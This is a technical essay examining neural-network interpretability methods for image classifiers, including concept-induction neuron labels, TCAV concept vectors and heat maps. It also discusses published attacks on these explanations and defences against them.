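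Even "cross_walk" may be too specific. The 2026 article also uses the language model GPT-4 to propose labels, and for neuron 1 it proposed "Street Scene". Pictures of street scenes activated the neuron 92.1% of the time, compared with 29.9% for pictures of GPT-4's other labels, which is almost the same result as for "cross_walk". Other pictures that activated neuron 1 included central reservations, roads with cars and fire hydrants, and Dalal and colleagues suspect that it was responding to other parts of the road. "Street" is also one of the ten scenes the network has to recognise, so a street detector would help with that task.

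The test can't settle this, because crosswalk pictures nearly always show streets, while many of the pictures it compares them with show kitchens and bathrooms. The test has the same weakness as the CLEVR-Hans3 validation pictures, in which the large cube in class 1 was always grey. Pictures of streets without crosswalks are easy to find and would separate the two labels.

### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

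CLIP-Dissect, the other method in the comparison, needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a word fits a picture, to label each neuron with the one of 20,000 common English words that best matches its activation pattern. GPT-4 received the annotated objects, but not the pictures, from the positive examples and a few negative ones, and had to name what set the positive examples apart.

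All three methods then went through the same confirmation test. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect each proposed concept from the activations of all 64 neurons together, which is how one obtains a concept activation vector:

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Concepts tested on the whole layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 69 | 91.5% |
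| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 22 | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 21 | 87.6% |

Dalal and colleagues' conclusion that concept induction performed best is true if the aim is to collect many different labels, but GPT-4 found a confirmed label for more neurons. They count two of GPT-4's 27 labels as failing the statistical test, but one of these failures looks like a misprint, because a z-score of −2.4 normally gives a p-value of 0.016, not the reported 0.164. GPT-4's labels are mostly names of scenes, such as "Bathroom" and "Living Room". They are less informative than "soap dispenser", but they may well be more accurate for a layer used to tell scenes apart. GPT-4 even did better on neuron 58. Its label, "Kitchen Scenario", failed the 80% rule, but 29% of the pictures for that label activated the neuron, compared with 11% of other pictures.

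Concept induction and CLIP-Dissect have nearly equal whole-layer results. Dalal and colleagues argue that concept induction's much longer list lowers its average, and they note that its best 22 concepts average 96.0%. But comparing those 22 with all 22 of CLIP-Dissect's concepts is unfair, because picking the best third of any long list raises its average.

These results are more interesting as evidence about where the network keeps its information. The classifiers detected 68 of the 69 concepts with at least 80% accuracy, although most of the labels from concept induction had failed for the single neuron they were meant to describe. The layer as a whole may therefore contain information about an object that no single neuron represents. Dalal and colleagues describe this distribution of information over several neurons as unsurprising.

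They also stress that anyone can follow the reasoning behind a label from concept induction, whereas CLIP and GPT-4 are black boxes themselves. This helps people find mistakes, but it doesn't make the labels more likely to be true, since the search reached "plank, casserole" by the same traceable steps as "cross_walk".

### Which explanations people preferred

People preferred explanations from humans and GPT-4 to the traceable ones from ECII. In a study with 300 crowd workers, of whom 35 failed the attention checks, participants looked at two groups of photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and chose which of two lists of seven concepts described the difference more accurately. Each list came from people, GPT-4 or ECII. Participants preferred the human list to ECII's 83% of the time and to GPT-4's 69% of the time, and they preferred GPT-4's list to ECII's 63% of the time.

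ECII listed objects in the bakery pictures but didn't identify the scenes as bakeries. GPT-4 wrongly included "Public Transport" in its list for beauty salons and forest paths. Dalal and colleagues suspect that stray words in the annotations, such as "streetcar", misled it.

None of these explanations described a neuron. The participants compared lists with photographs, so their preferences measure how well the lists describe pictures. In a similar test, participants could prefer a neuron's label even if it were not faithful to the neuron.

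### Error margins

The 2026 article deals with the problem of unwanted responses by giving each label an error margin. This is the share of pictures without the labelled object that still activate the neuron above a chosen threshold:

| Neuron and label | Any activation | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "cross_walk" | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 43, "central_reservation" | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
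| 62, "buffet" | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the right pictures. For neuron 1, 40% of the highest activation is 4.36, while the median activation for the held-out crosswalk pictures was 4.13. So at this threshold, which has a 1.5% error margin, the neuron misses more than half of the crosswalk pictures. The article's table doesn't show this because it reports the share of correct pictures only for a threshold of zero.

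Dalal and colleagues also misread what a margin means. They write that if neuron 62 passes the 20% threshold, it has detected a buffet, and that this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of pictures without a buffet that pass the threshold. The share of detections that are wrong depends on how common buffets are. If a fraction $b$ of all pictures contain one, a fraction $t$ of those pass the threshold, and $q$ is the error margin, then

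$$\text{share of detections that are wrong} = \frac{(1-b)\,q}{(1-b)\,q + b\,t}.$$

Suppose one picture in a hundred contains a buffet and the neuron detects every buffet. With $q = 0.124$, about 92% of its detections are wrong. If half of all pictures contain a buffet, 11% are wrong.

To check whether the margins hold for other pictures, the researchers used 1,050 photographs from ADE20K and paid crowd workers to add missing annotations. They report that the margins from Google's pictures hold or even improve. This is fair for low thresholds, where the error rate rose for only 5 of the 33 concepts, but it rose for 15 at the 40% threshold and 18 at the 60% threshold. Crosswalks are among the worst cases. Their error rate rose from 6.8% to 16.4% at the 20% threshold and from 1.5% to 9.8% at the 40% threshold.

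The statistical tests obscure some of these increases. The researchers first selected the concepts for which the two collections differed significantly, so crosswalks at the 40% threshold counted as "confirmed" even though their error rate had risen. They then tested whether error rates had fallen across the selected concepts. At the 60% threshold the p-value was 0.058, above their own cutoff of 0.05, but they treat the result as a success.

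### Groups of neurons

Error margins are more useful when several neurons have to agree. Four neurons had labels or lower-ranked descriptions that involved skyscrapers, and requiring more of them to be active at once gave these results:

| Neurons that must be active | Skyscraper pictures, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
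| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

Some decline is inevitable, because four neurons can't all be active more often than any one of them is. But requiring all four neurons to be active, instead of just one, removes 76% of the false alarms and only 19% of the correct responses. This is good evidence that the group carries information about skyscrapers that no single neuron does, and it is Dalal and colleagues' best answer to the objection that information is spread across neurons.

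It is only a partial answer, since 64 neurons can form $2^{64}$ groups, too many to test. The researchers therefore combine only neurons with related labels. If the network recognised skyscrapers from a combination of neurons labelled "pillow", "road" and "teapot", they would miss that combination.

### Where the words come from

Faults in the annotations and the ontology carry over to the labels. Dalal and colleagues found ADE20K's annotations too incomplete to check their error margins, so they hired people to improve the annotations. But the search had already used the original annotations to produce the labels. They list the dependence on annotations as a limitation and hope to reduce it with methods that need fewer of them.

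The ontology also creates a problem with ambiguous words, because the program links an annotation to a Wikipedia class if the two have the same spelling. The confirmation test then searches for pictures using the same word. This seems harmless for "skyscraper", but one of neuron 34's descriptions includes "crane", which may be a bird or a machine.

The first two descriptions of neuron 62 were both "sideboard", but only about 21% of pictures of sideboards activated it. The third, "buffet", can mean much the same piece of furniture, and it passed, with 83.6% of its pictures activating the neuron. A search for "buffet" probably returns many pictures of tables covered in food, so the test may have confirmed a different meaning from the one in the annotations. GPT-4 labelled the neuron "Dining Room", and 95% of dining-room pictures activated it.

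An ontology of objects cannot describe a neuron that responds to something other than an object. Dalal and colleagues said in 2023 that the neurons they studied might respond to colours, contrasts, or the position of lines and round shapes, and that a suitable knowledge base could include such features. They tried this in a later study of agricultural classifiers.

### Crop classifiers at three depths

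*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) starts from earlier work that trained networks to recognise crops, weeds and plant diseases, then tested them on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, most of which showed little but background. On WeedCrop, a two-class dataset, the networks still labelled 86% to 92% of the patches correctly. Uneven class sizes can explain part of this, but the networks seem to have learned something from the background as well.

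To find out what, the researchers dispensed with annotated objects. For each patch, a program calculated 338 measurements of edges, textures and other visual features. They divided each measurement into ranges and recorded in a knowledge graph which range every patch fell into. They then took four network designs, five datasets and five patch positions, selected 50 neurons from each of three layers, and followed these steps:

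1. Use 70% of the patches to find a description for each neuron, with the same 80% and 20% limits as before. (Patches that didn't activate the neuron at all no longer count as negative examples.)
2. Among the remaining 30%, compare the patches that fit the description with those that don't.
3. Accept the description if the fitting patches activate the neuron significantly more and the difference is at least of medium size.

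This is a better test than the 80% rule because it always compares the right pictures with the wrong ones. It also avoids the problem with search words. Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of features, 48,013 produced a description that the researchers could test, and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. For one family, Zernike moments, every description the search returned was "Thing", the category that includes everything, and the researchers filtered these answers out.

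Descriptions passed most often in the middle of the networks (40.2%), less often later on (26.9%), and least often in the deep layer (12.0%). Edges and textures had the highest pass rates. The researchers infer that networks represent the visual features of the background mainly at intermediate depths, while deeper neurons are more selective.

The choice of vocabulary may explain some of this pattern. Deep neurons may respond to leaves or flowers, which ranges of edge measurements can't describe well. The researchers also didn't test every family of features at every depth. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families suited each layer, and families that do well overall may have been tested more in the middle layers. A fair comparison of depths would require testing the same families at every layer.

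They also checked whether networks that rely more on background have more neurons with accepted descriptions:

| Dataset | Patch accuracy above chance, in percentage points | Accepted descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-102 flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |

There is no clear relation between relying on the background and having neurons that people can describe. Dalal and colleagues conclude that these are different aspects of a network, which seems right. A network may have a neuron that responds to the texture of soil without making any use of soil, or it may use soil through neurons that no one has managed to describe.

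The new vocabulary can also be harder to understand. A description such as "the third Gabor measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150" may be right but mean nothing to a farmer, while anybody can understand "this neuron responds to crosswalks", which may be wrong.

### Whether a labelled neuron affects the output

All these tests measure when a neuron activates, but not what its activation does. The last hidden layer of a classifier normally feeds straight into the output. In that case, the score for a class $c$ is

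$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{cj}$ is the weight that connects it to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. If neuron 1 has a weight near zero for every class, it can detect crosswalks perfectly and the network will label its pictures in the same way without it. "Crosswalk" would then be a faithful description of the neuron and a useless explanation of the network's decisions.

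Anyone who has the network also has its weights, and could easily check this by multiplying neuron 1's activation by its weight for "street", or by setting the activation to zero and counting how many street pictures the network then gets wrong. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar when they suppressed the "ends in 6" features and the sum came out as 98.

The Kansas State tests don't include such a step. The agricultural study comes closest, because it selects neurons partly by how well their activation tracks the network's confidence in its predictions. Neurons selected this way are more likely to matter, but a neuron's activation can track the network's confidence without contributing to it.

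Guan and others (2024) aim more directly at this gap with a method called knowledge-aware neuron interpretation. As Dalal and colleagues describe it, the method also explains a scene classifier, but it takes each scene's core concepts from ConceptNet. It goes further than the Kansas State work in trying to use those concepts to change the model's behaviour. A label that passes this kind of test is evidence about the decision as well as the neuron, provided that the researchers make the right comparison. For example, a rise in missed bedrooms after suppressing ten neurons labelled "bed" supports the label only if suppressing ten other, equally active neurons has a smaller effect.

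## Attacks on explanations that do read internal activity

Nobody was trying to mislead the researchers when concept induction gave a hidden neuron the label "plank, casserole". But other explanations that use a network's weights or internal activity have been attacked deliberately. The results help show whether looking inside a network is enough to make an explanation trustworthy.

### Heat maps that move while the label stays the same

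A heat map colours each pixel of a photograph according to how much it supposedly mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for the label it chose, the importance of pixel $j$ is

$$I_j(x)=\frac{|\partial S/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial S/\partial x_i|}.$$

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Their attacker has full access to the network and may change each colour value in the photograph by a small amount, at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attack works like this:

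1. Choose a goal, such as making the most important pixels less important, moving the map's centre of mass, or concentrating importance in a particular area.
2. Change the photograph slightly in the direction that most advances the goal, and repeat this 300 times.
3. From all the versions, keep the one that comes closest to the goal and still gets the original label.

They tried this on 512 photographs that a network called SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. The attack worked on gradient maps and on two more elaborate kinds, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, although it was least effective on integrated gradients. In one example, the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck", but the heat map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

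Random noise of the same size also disturbed the maps, leaving on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. The maps would look more stable to a reader than this figure suggests, because the noise shuffled importance among pixels without much changing a map's overall shape. The attack that moved the centre of mass did change the shape.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that contributed most to it. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, small changes to a test picture replaced three of the five most influential training pictures. In one case, the network's confidence that the picture showed a sunflower increased, but the training pictures ranked most influential were now pink and red roses.

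Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the heat map match a picture of the attacker's choice. If $h(x)$ is the map, $g(x)$ the network's output and $h^t$ the target map, their program looks for an altered photograph $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term makes the map more like the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. This attacker also needs full access to the network. Dombrowski and colleagues altered 100 photographs for each of six kinds of heat map, using the map of another randomly chosen photograph as the target. The maps closely resembled their targets, no label changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. One altered photograph produced a heat map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

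### Why the gradient turns

A network with two inputs is enough to show the geometric reason. Suppose that its output is the larger of the two:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{relu}(x_1-x_2),$$

where relu, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. At $(1,\,0.99)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the heat map gives all the importance to the first input. At $(0.99,\,1)$ the output is still 1, but the gradient is $(0,1)$ and the second input gets all the importance. Neither input moved by more than 0.01.

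The points where the output equals 1 form two straight lines that meet in a corner at $(1,1)$. The gradient is perpendicular to whichever line the input is on, so it turns by 90 degrees when the input moves around the corner. A real network has far more inputs and many such corners. The attacker has to find a nearby corner and move the input around it while keeping the output constant.

Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound. They replace relu with a rounded version, softplus, whose parameter $\beta$ controls how sharp the bend is:

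$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z}).$$

Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $d(p,p_0)$ be the distance between two inputs measured along the surface of constant output. Under some conditions on the network,

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's sharpest curvature and $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $\beta$ rounds off the corners and so limits how far a given change can turn the gradient.

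Ghorbani and colleagues emphasise the number of inputs. They consider a network with a single unit, $S=g(w^\top x)$, and an attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction. The relative change in each pixel's gradient is then proportional to $\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$. If $w$ has length 1, $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. But every pixel's gradient changes by the same factor, so the normalised map defined above is $|w_j|/\|w\|_1$ at every input, and the attack can't change it. Redistributing importance among the pixels requires at least two units whose weight vectors point in different directions, as in the example with the maximum.

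Both gradients in that example are correct. At $(1,\,0.99)$, a tiny change in the second input doesn't change the output. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results, saying that the maps accurately measure the network's sensitivity at each input, but that this sensitivity is itself fragile. A gradient map can therefore be faithful in a narrow sense and still mislead the doctor, who wants to know which part of the tissue the diagnosis depends on, not what an infinitesimal change would do.

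### Smoother maps and altered networks

The bound suggests a defence that leaves the network unchanged and calculates the heat map from a copy with a small $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a value of about 1 recovered the original maps from the manipulated photographs. The smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted them directly. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, protected the maps about as well but took more computation.

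In the two-input example with $\beta=1$, the gradient at $(1,\,0.99)$ becomes about $(0.502,\,0.498)$, and swapping the inputs hardly changes it. But the map now describes a different function. At $(1,\,0.5)$ it gives the second input 38% of the importance, although that input would have to double before it affected the original network's output. Whether this makes the map less faithful depends on the size of the input changes the reader is considering.

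Developers can also train the network itself to produce steadier maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) did this by including manipulated images in training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this made gradient maps much more robust with little effect on accuracy. The digits are small and simple, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

None of this helps if the network's owner is the attacker. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* uses a theorem from geometry to show why. Real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A model's behavior on that surface determines its slope along the surface, but the owner can choose its slope in perpendicular directions.

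Suppose that two inputs are equal in every real case. Then all the models

$$f_c(x)=(1-c)\,x_1+c\,x_2$$

give the same output on real data, whatever the value of $c$. Their gradients are $(1-c,\,c)$, so $c=0$ gives the first input all the importance and $c=1$ gives it to the second. An owner who wants to hide the use of $x_1$ can pick $c=1$. One response is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data. That part is $(0.5,\,0.5)$ for every $c$, so the owner can no longer manipulate it, but it also can't reveal which of the two inputs the model reads.

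### Making corgis matter to honeycombs

Concept activation vectors describe a network in words such as "striped" instead of pixels. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors*, or TCAV, uses them to measure whether a concept matters to a class. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the activity in layer $\ell$, $h_k$ the rest of the network up to its score for class $k$, and $v$ the concept's vector. The sensitivity for one image is

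$$S(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(f_\ell(x)\bigr)\cdot v.$$

An image's sensitivity to the concept "striped" is positive if pushing the model's internal activity slightly towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra". The usual TCAV score is the share of zebra images with positive sensitivity.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method, included a small test with images altered so that a network would mistake them for zebras. The scores for "striped" were distributed differently for real zebras and the altered images, and the paper suggested using this difference to detect such attacks. The attack targeted the network's label, and the explanation worked properly.

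Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge attack the explanation in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They leave the network and the zebra images untouched and alter only the pictures that define the concept, of which there may be just 40. For each concept picture $x_i$, the attacker finds a small change $\delta_i$ that moves its internal activity towards a chosen point $\mu$:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\bigl\|f_\ell(x_i+\delta)-\mu\bigr\|.$$

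The attack sets $\mu$ to the average activity for 1,000 unrelated pictures when it aims to make a concept look irrelevant. When it aims to make the concept look like a different one, it uses the average for pictures of that other concept. The limit $\epsilon$ is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the same as in the heat-map attack.

After the attack, the importance of "scaly" to a network's snake classes fell sharply in most layers, though it barely changed for green snakes in one layer. When Brown and Kvinge pushed pictures of corgis towards the texture "honeycombed", TCAV rated "corgi" as important to the class "honeycomb" in every layer they tested.

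The attacker doesn't need access to the network under inspection. Pictures of stripes altered using InceptionV1 also made MobileNetV2 and a Vision Transformer appear insensitive to stripes. The attacker also doesn't need to know which explanation method is being attacked, as long as the method uses a linear classifier to separate concept pictures from other pictures.

They showed this with faceted feature visualisation, which draws an image that strongly activates a given neuron and steers the drawing towards a concept. When the concept pictures were altered, the drawings for "striped" and "dots" no longer looked striped or dotted. On a standard measure of visual distance, two runs with different sets of clean pictures were 0.26 apart, while the run with altered pictures was 1.34 from one and 1.39 from the other.

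*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines the reliability of feature visualisations more broadly. These images seldom look like photographs, which is one reason to doubt them. In principle, an owner could build a network that processes the two differently, much as the classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP treat altered records differently from real ones. The visualisation would then show what activates a neuron while the image is being generated, not what activates it in use.

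### Concept pictures from a knowledge graph

If the concept pictures are the weak point, where they come from matters. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, propose collecting them with the help of a knowledge graph:

1. The user types a word such as "house" and picks the intended meaning from a list that also includes a television drama and a style of dance music.
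2. The graph offers broader concepts ("building") and narrower ones ("cottage"), and the user decides which to include.
3. A program downloads pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive, that volunteers have linked to those concepts, or sentences from the matching Wikipedia articles.

The first step would have helped with the ambiguous neuron labels "crane" and "buffet", because each meaning has its own identifier in Wikidata.

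Tětková and colleagues call the resulting concept vectors robust. For "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle", they drew ten random sets of negative examples and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across two image models and two language models, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. These are far higher than unrelated directions would give, but they correspond to angles of about 54 to 31 degrees, so a sensitivity score could still change sign.

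The vectors varied much more when the concept pictures came from another source. For five other concepts, including "cat" and "bicycle", vectors trained on Wikimedia pictures had a similarity of 0.15 to 0.5 to vectors trained on Pascal VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs. For the image model data2vec before fine-tuning, the highest similarity was about 0.35. In the same model, the vectors for different kinds of fruit had an average similarity of 0.39. Vectors for the same concept from two sources can therefore differ at least as much as vectors for different fruits, although a shared pool of negative pictures may have made the fruit vectors more alike. Tětková and colleagues acknowledge that the variation between sources "should not be disregarded".

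### Stability is not resistance

Tětková and colleagues did not test an attacker, and their result says little about what one could do. The difference is easiest to see for the simplest kind of concept vector, which points from the average activity for non-concept examples to the average activity for concept examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat this vector as random, because it depends on which examples someone happens to draw. If the two kinds of examples have average activities $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$, spreads $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$, and sample sizes $n_C$ and $n_N$, then

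$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\mu_C-\mu_N,\qquad \text{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C}+\frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}.$$

Drawing new examples from the same source reveals the covariance, which shrinks as the samples grow. An attacker changes the mean. If someone alters a share $p$ of the concept pictures so that their activity centres on another concept's average, $\mu_T$, the expected vector becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=(1-p)\,\mu_C+p\,\mu_T-\mu_N.$$

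With $p=1$, this is exactly the vector for the attacker's concept. The sample sizes don't appear in the formula, so larger samples make the vector more stable but don't correct it.

Brown and Kvinge's experiments support this. They repeated each TCAV test with 70 different sets of random negative pictures, to make sure that their results didn't depend on a lucky choice. An inspector who did the same as a safety check would have got consistently wrong answers across all 70 runs.

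The source of the negative pictures also matters, because $\mu_N$ is part of the mean too. Schnoor and colleagues regard the choice of negative examples as rather arbitrary and largely overlooked. To explore the worst case, they searched for a vector that would raise or lower the sensitivity scores of chosen classes, and they shifted the scores of three classes in a small image network. They adjusted the vector directly, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find negative pictures that would produce it. Switching to FastCAV, a newer method, doesn't prevent the problem, because they prove that its vector has the same direction as the simple one and differs only in length.

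*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reports that TCAV's results vary significantly with the random seed, even without an attack, because the random examples may overlap with the concept. It proposes combining the vectors from several linear models, which reduces the effect of chance. But by the argument above, this would do little against someone who had altered all the concept pictures.

Drawing concept pictures from a public graph may also let attackers tamper with them, since volunteers can upload pictures to Wikimedia Commons. This would be harder for concepts with more pictures. To control half of a typical sample, an attacker would have to replace more than 15,000 of the 31,158 cat pictures that Tětková and colleagues' search found, but only 64 of the 128 tow truck pictures. Resizing the pictures might also spoil alterations this subtle.

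### A dog explained by its wings

Knowledge graphs can also serve as a defence. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* presents AGAIN, a system that checks explanations against rules about the world. The paper's first example is a picture that a network labels "dog" and explains with the concepts "wings" and "plume".

AGAIN is built on a concept bottleneck model, which has two parts. One part turns the image into a list of scores for concepts such as "wings", and the other chooses a label using only those scores. The list is both the explanation and the internal activity from which the model calculates its answer. An attacker who slightly alters the image can change the list without changing the label. AGAIN then does the following:

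1. It compares the label and the concepts with a graph of rules. A rule states that two things go together or exclude each other, as dogs and wings do, and has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. It calculates how probable the concepts $c$ are given the label $y$, where $\psi_i$ is 1 if rule $i$ holds and 0 if not:

$$P(c\mid y)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i(c,y)\bigr)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\bigl(\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i(c',y)\bigr)}.$$

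3. It flags the explanation if this is not above 90% of the highest value that any list of concepts could reach.
4. For each broken rule in a flagged explanation, it finds the concepts whose reversal would most increase the total weight of the rules that hold, and it reverses them.
5. It passes the corrected list to the second part of the model, which chooses the label again.

The threshold is strict. Since $\ln 0.9$ is about $-0.105$, the system flags any explanation whose total is at least 0.105 below the best possible total. Breaking a single rule with a weight of 0.9 would lower the probability to 41% of its maximum.

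The main tests used photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts and 15,063 rules, and the hospital records of 17,289 patients. The chief measure is the logical satisfaction metric (LSM), which is supposed to express how far an explanation obeys the rules, weighted by their importance. The paper gives its maximum as 1, for an explanation that obeys them all, and reports scores out of 100. These are some results with "unknown" perturbations, meaning kinds that the models had not trained against, at magnitude 32, the largest tested:

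| Model | Birds, no attack | Birds, attack | Patients, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard AR | 85.6 | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| ProtoCBM | 97.3 | 54.1 | 69.4 |
| ECBMs | 96.4 | 64.4 | 66.1 |
| MBM, which also uses rules | 96.2 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| AGAIN | 96.3 | 92.1 | 92.3 |

The paper claims that earlier models scored below 48 at this magnitude while AGAIN reached 92.30. But in its own results, ProtoCBM and ECBMs scored above 48 on both datasets, and MBM, the fairest comparison, came within about eight points of AGAIN.

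The definition of the measure is also doubtful. The printed formula is

$$\text{LSM}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_i w_i\psi_i\bigr)}{\prod_i w_i\,e}\right].$$

If every weight is 1, an explanation that obeys all the rules scores 1, and breaking one rule cuts the score to 0.37. But if there is one rule with a weight of 0.5, obeying it scores 1.21, which is above the stated maximum. So a score of 40 could mean one broken rule or a majority of them, depending on what the researchers calculated. The scores are better evidence of how the models rank than of how badly their explanations failed.

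AGAIN also has an advantage because it edits its explanations until they fit the rules and is then scored on how well they fit. A fairer measure is the share of concepts that match human labels for the picture. By that measure, the rules did help to recover what was in the pictures. At magnitude 32 on the bird pictures, AGAIN scored 93.9%, while the ordinary concept bottleneck models scored 79% to 82% even after training against attacks.

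### What the correction hides

The features the model responded to may differ from those in the picture. Suppose the first part of the model gave "wings" a high score, and the second part used that score in choosing "dog". Then "wings" is a faithful explanation, however absurd, and it alerts the user to a serious fault. Replacing it with "fur" and "four legs" makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model's decision.

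AGAIN partly avoids this problem because it chooses the label again from the corrected concepts, so the new explanation is faithful to the last step of the new decision. But a rule added "fur" to the list although the network had not found fur in the image, and a user who sees only the final version would not learn that the network had found wings. If a designer used the same rules to edit an explanation without choosing the label again, the explanation would not be faithful even to that last step.

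The correction is most harmful when the label is wrong. If a network labels a picture of a pigeon "dog", the concept "wings" correctly describes the picture and is the best clue that the label is wrong. AGAIN would treat the label as correct and remove "wings". The paper acknowledges that wrong labels lead to wrong corrections and leaves the problem to future work. The bird classifier was wrong about 40% of the time, but the damage to individual explanations is often small because species share many features. This may be why so many concepts still matched the human labels.

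The rules are more useful for detecting attacks. At magnitude 32, AGAIN flagged 98.3% of the attacked bird explanations and left 97.7% of the others unflagged. Displaying "dog, because of wings" with a warning would keep the evidence and still protect the user.

Such an alarm would miss a false explanation that obeys the rules. The unknown perturbations in these tests were new to the models, but the paper doesn't describe an attacker who knew the rules and worked around them. An attacker who knew the rules could try to replace a spaniel's features with a terrier's and leave wings alone. One with write access to the graph could edit the rules, which could change the label as well as the explanation because the corrected concepts go back into the model.

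### One behaviour and several internal accounts

Reading a network's internals does solve a problem that defeats input-output explanations. Take two small networks whose inputs are each 0 or 1. Network A calculates

$$h_1=\text{relu}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-1),\quad \text{output}=h_1-2h_2,$$

and network B calculates

$$h_1=\text{relu}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\text{relu}(x_2-x_1),\quad \text{output}=h_1+h_2.$$

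| Inputs | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B both output 1 if exactly one input is on, so any explanation based only on inputs and outputs must be the same for both. Their hidden units show that A adds its inputs and B compares them.

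But more than one internal explanation can also fit the same network, as the concept vectors from Wikimedia and Pascal VOC show. In the later layers of data2vec before fine-tuning, vectors trained on Wikimedia pictures recognised the same concepts in Pascal VOC pictures with 65% to 85% accuracy, even though they pointed in a very different direction from the vectors trained on Pascal VOC itself. Each direction works fairly well as a detector, and there is no particular reason to treat either one as the network's own representation of a concept such as "cat". The features that Ameisen and colleagues used to trace Claude's arithmetic may have the same problem, because they also come from a training procedure that might give different results if repeated.

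Network A can itself be explained in two ways. It could be counting the inputs that are on and subtracting two if both are, or checking whether either input is on and canceling the result if both are. Both explanations give the right output every time, and both match the table if a researcher records only whether each hidden unit is active.

Suppressing a unit can show which of the two accounts is correct. With both inputs on and $h_2$ set to zero, the output should be 2 under the first account and 1 under the second. The network outputs 2, so the first account is correct. However, a researcher who checks only whether the output is closer to "yes" than to "no" would see "yes" for either output and could not choose between the accounts. Large networks rarely allow such exact comparisons, and even the suppression experiments on Claude's addition did not always give the predicted digit.
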